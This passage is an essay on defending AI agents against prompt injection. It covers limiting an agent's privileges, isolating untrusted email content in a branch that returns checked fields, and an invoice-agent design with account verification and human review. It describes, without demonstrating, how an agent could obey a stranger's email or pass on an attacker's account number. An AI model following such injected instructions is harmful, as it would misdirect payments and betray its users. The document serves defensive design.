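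The strictest view is that an agent that reads untrusted text should not hold powerful rights. This deals with prompt injection most directly. A model that obeys a stranger's email lacks the rights to do anything dangerous, so safety doesn't depend on an alert reviewer or on software that recognizes the attack. David C's advice to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text leads to the same conclusion.

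Such an agent can still be useful if a company divides the work. Salerno and colleagues describe a framework that processes untrusted material in a disposable branch and returns only checked, structured results, so the main agent never reads the untrusted material itself. Some danger remains because an attacker's bank account number can pass the checks on a field for bank account numbers. The separation also doesn't help when an agent misunderstands an honest request.

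These positions are easier to reconcile in a particular system than in the abstract. An invoice agent could use one model, with no access to payments, to extract the supplier, amount and account number from each email. A gateway could check the account number against the list of verified accounts and enforce a limit on the total. A person would review a payment only when the account is new or the amount is unusual, and would see the old and new account numbers side by side. They might have only a few payments to review each week, which would leave enough time to telephone the supplier.
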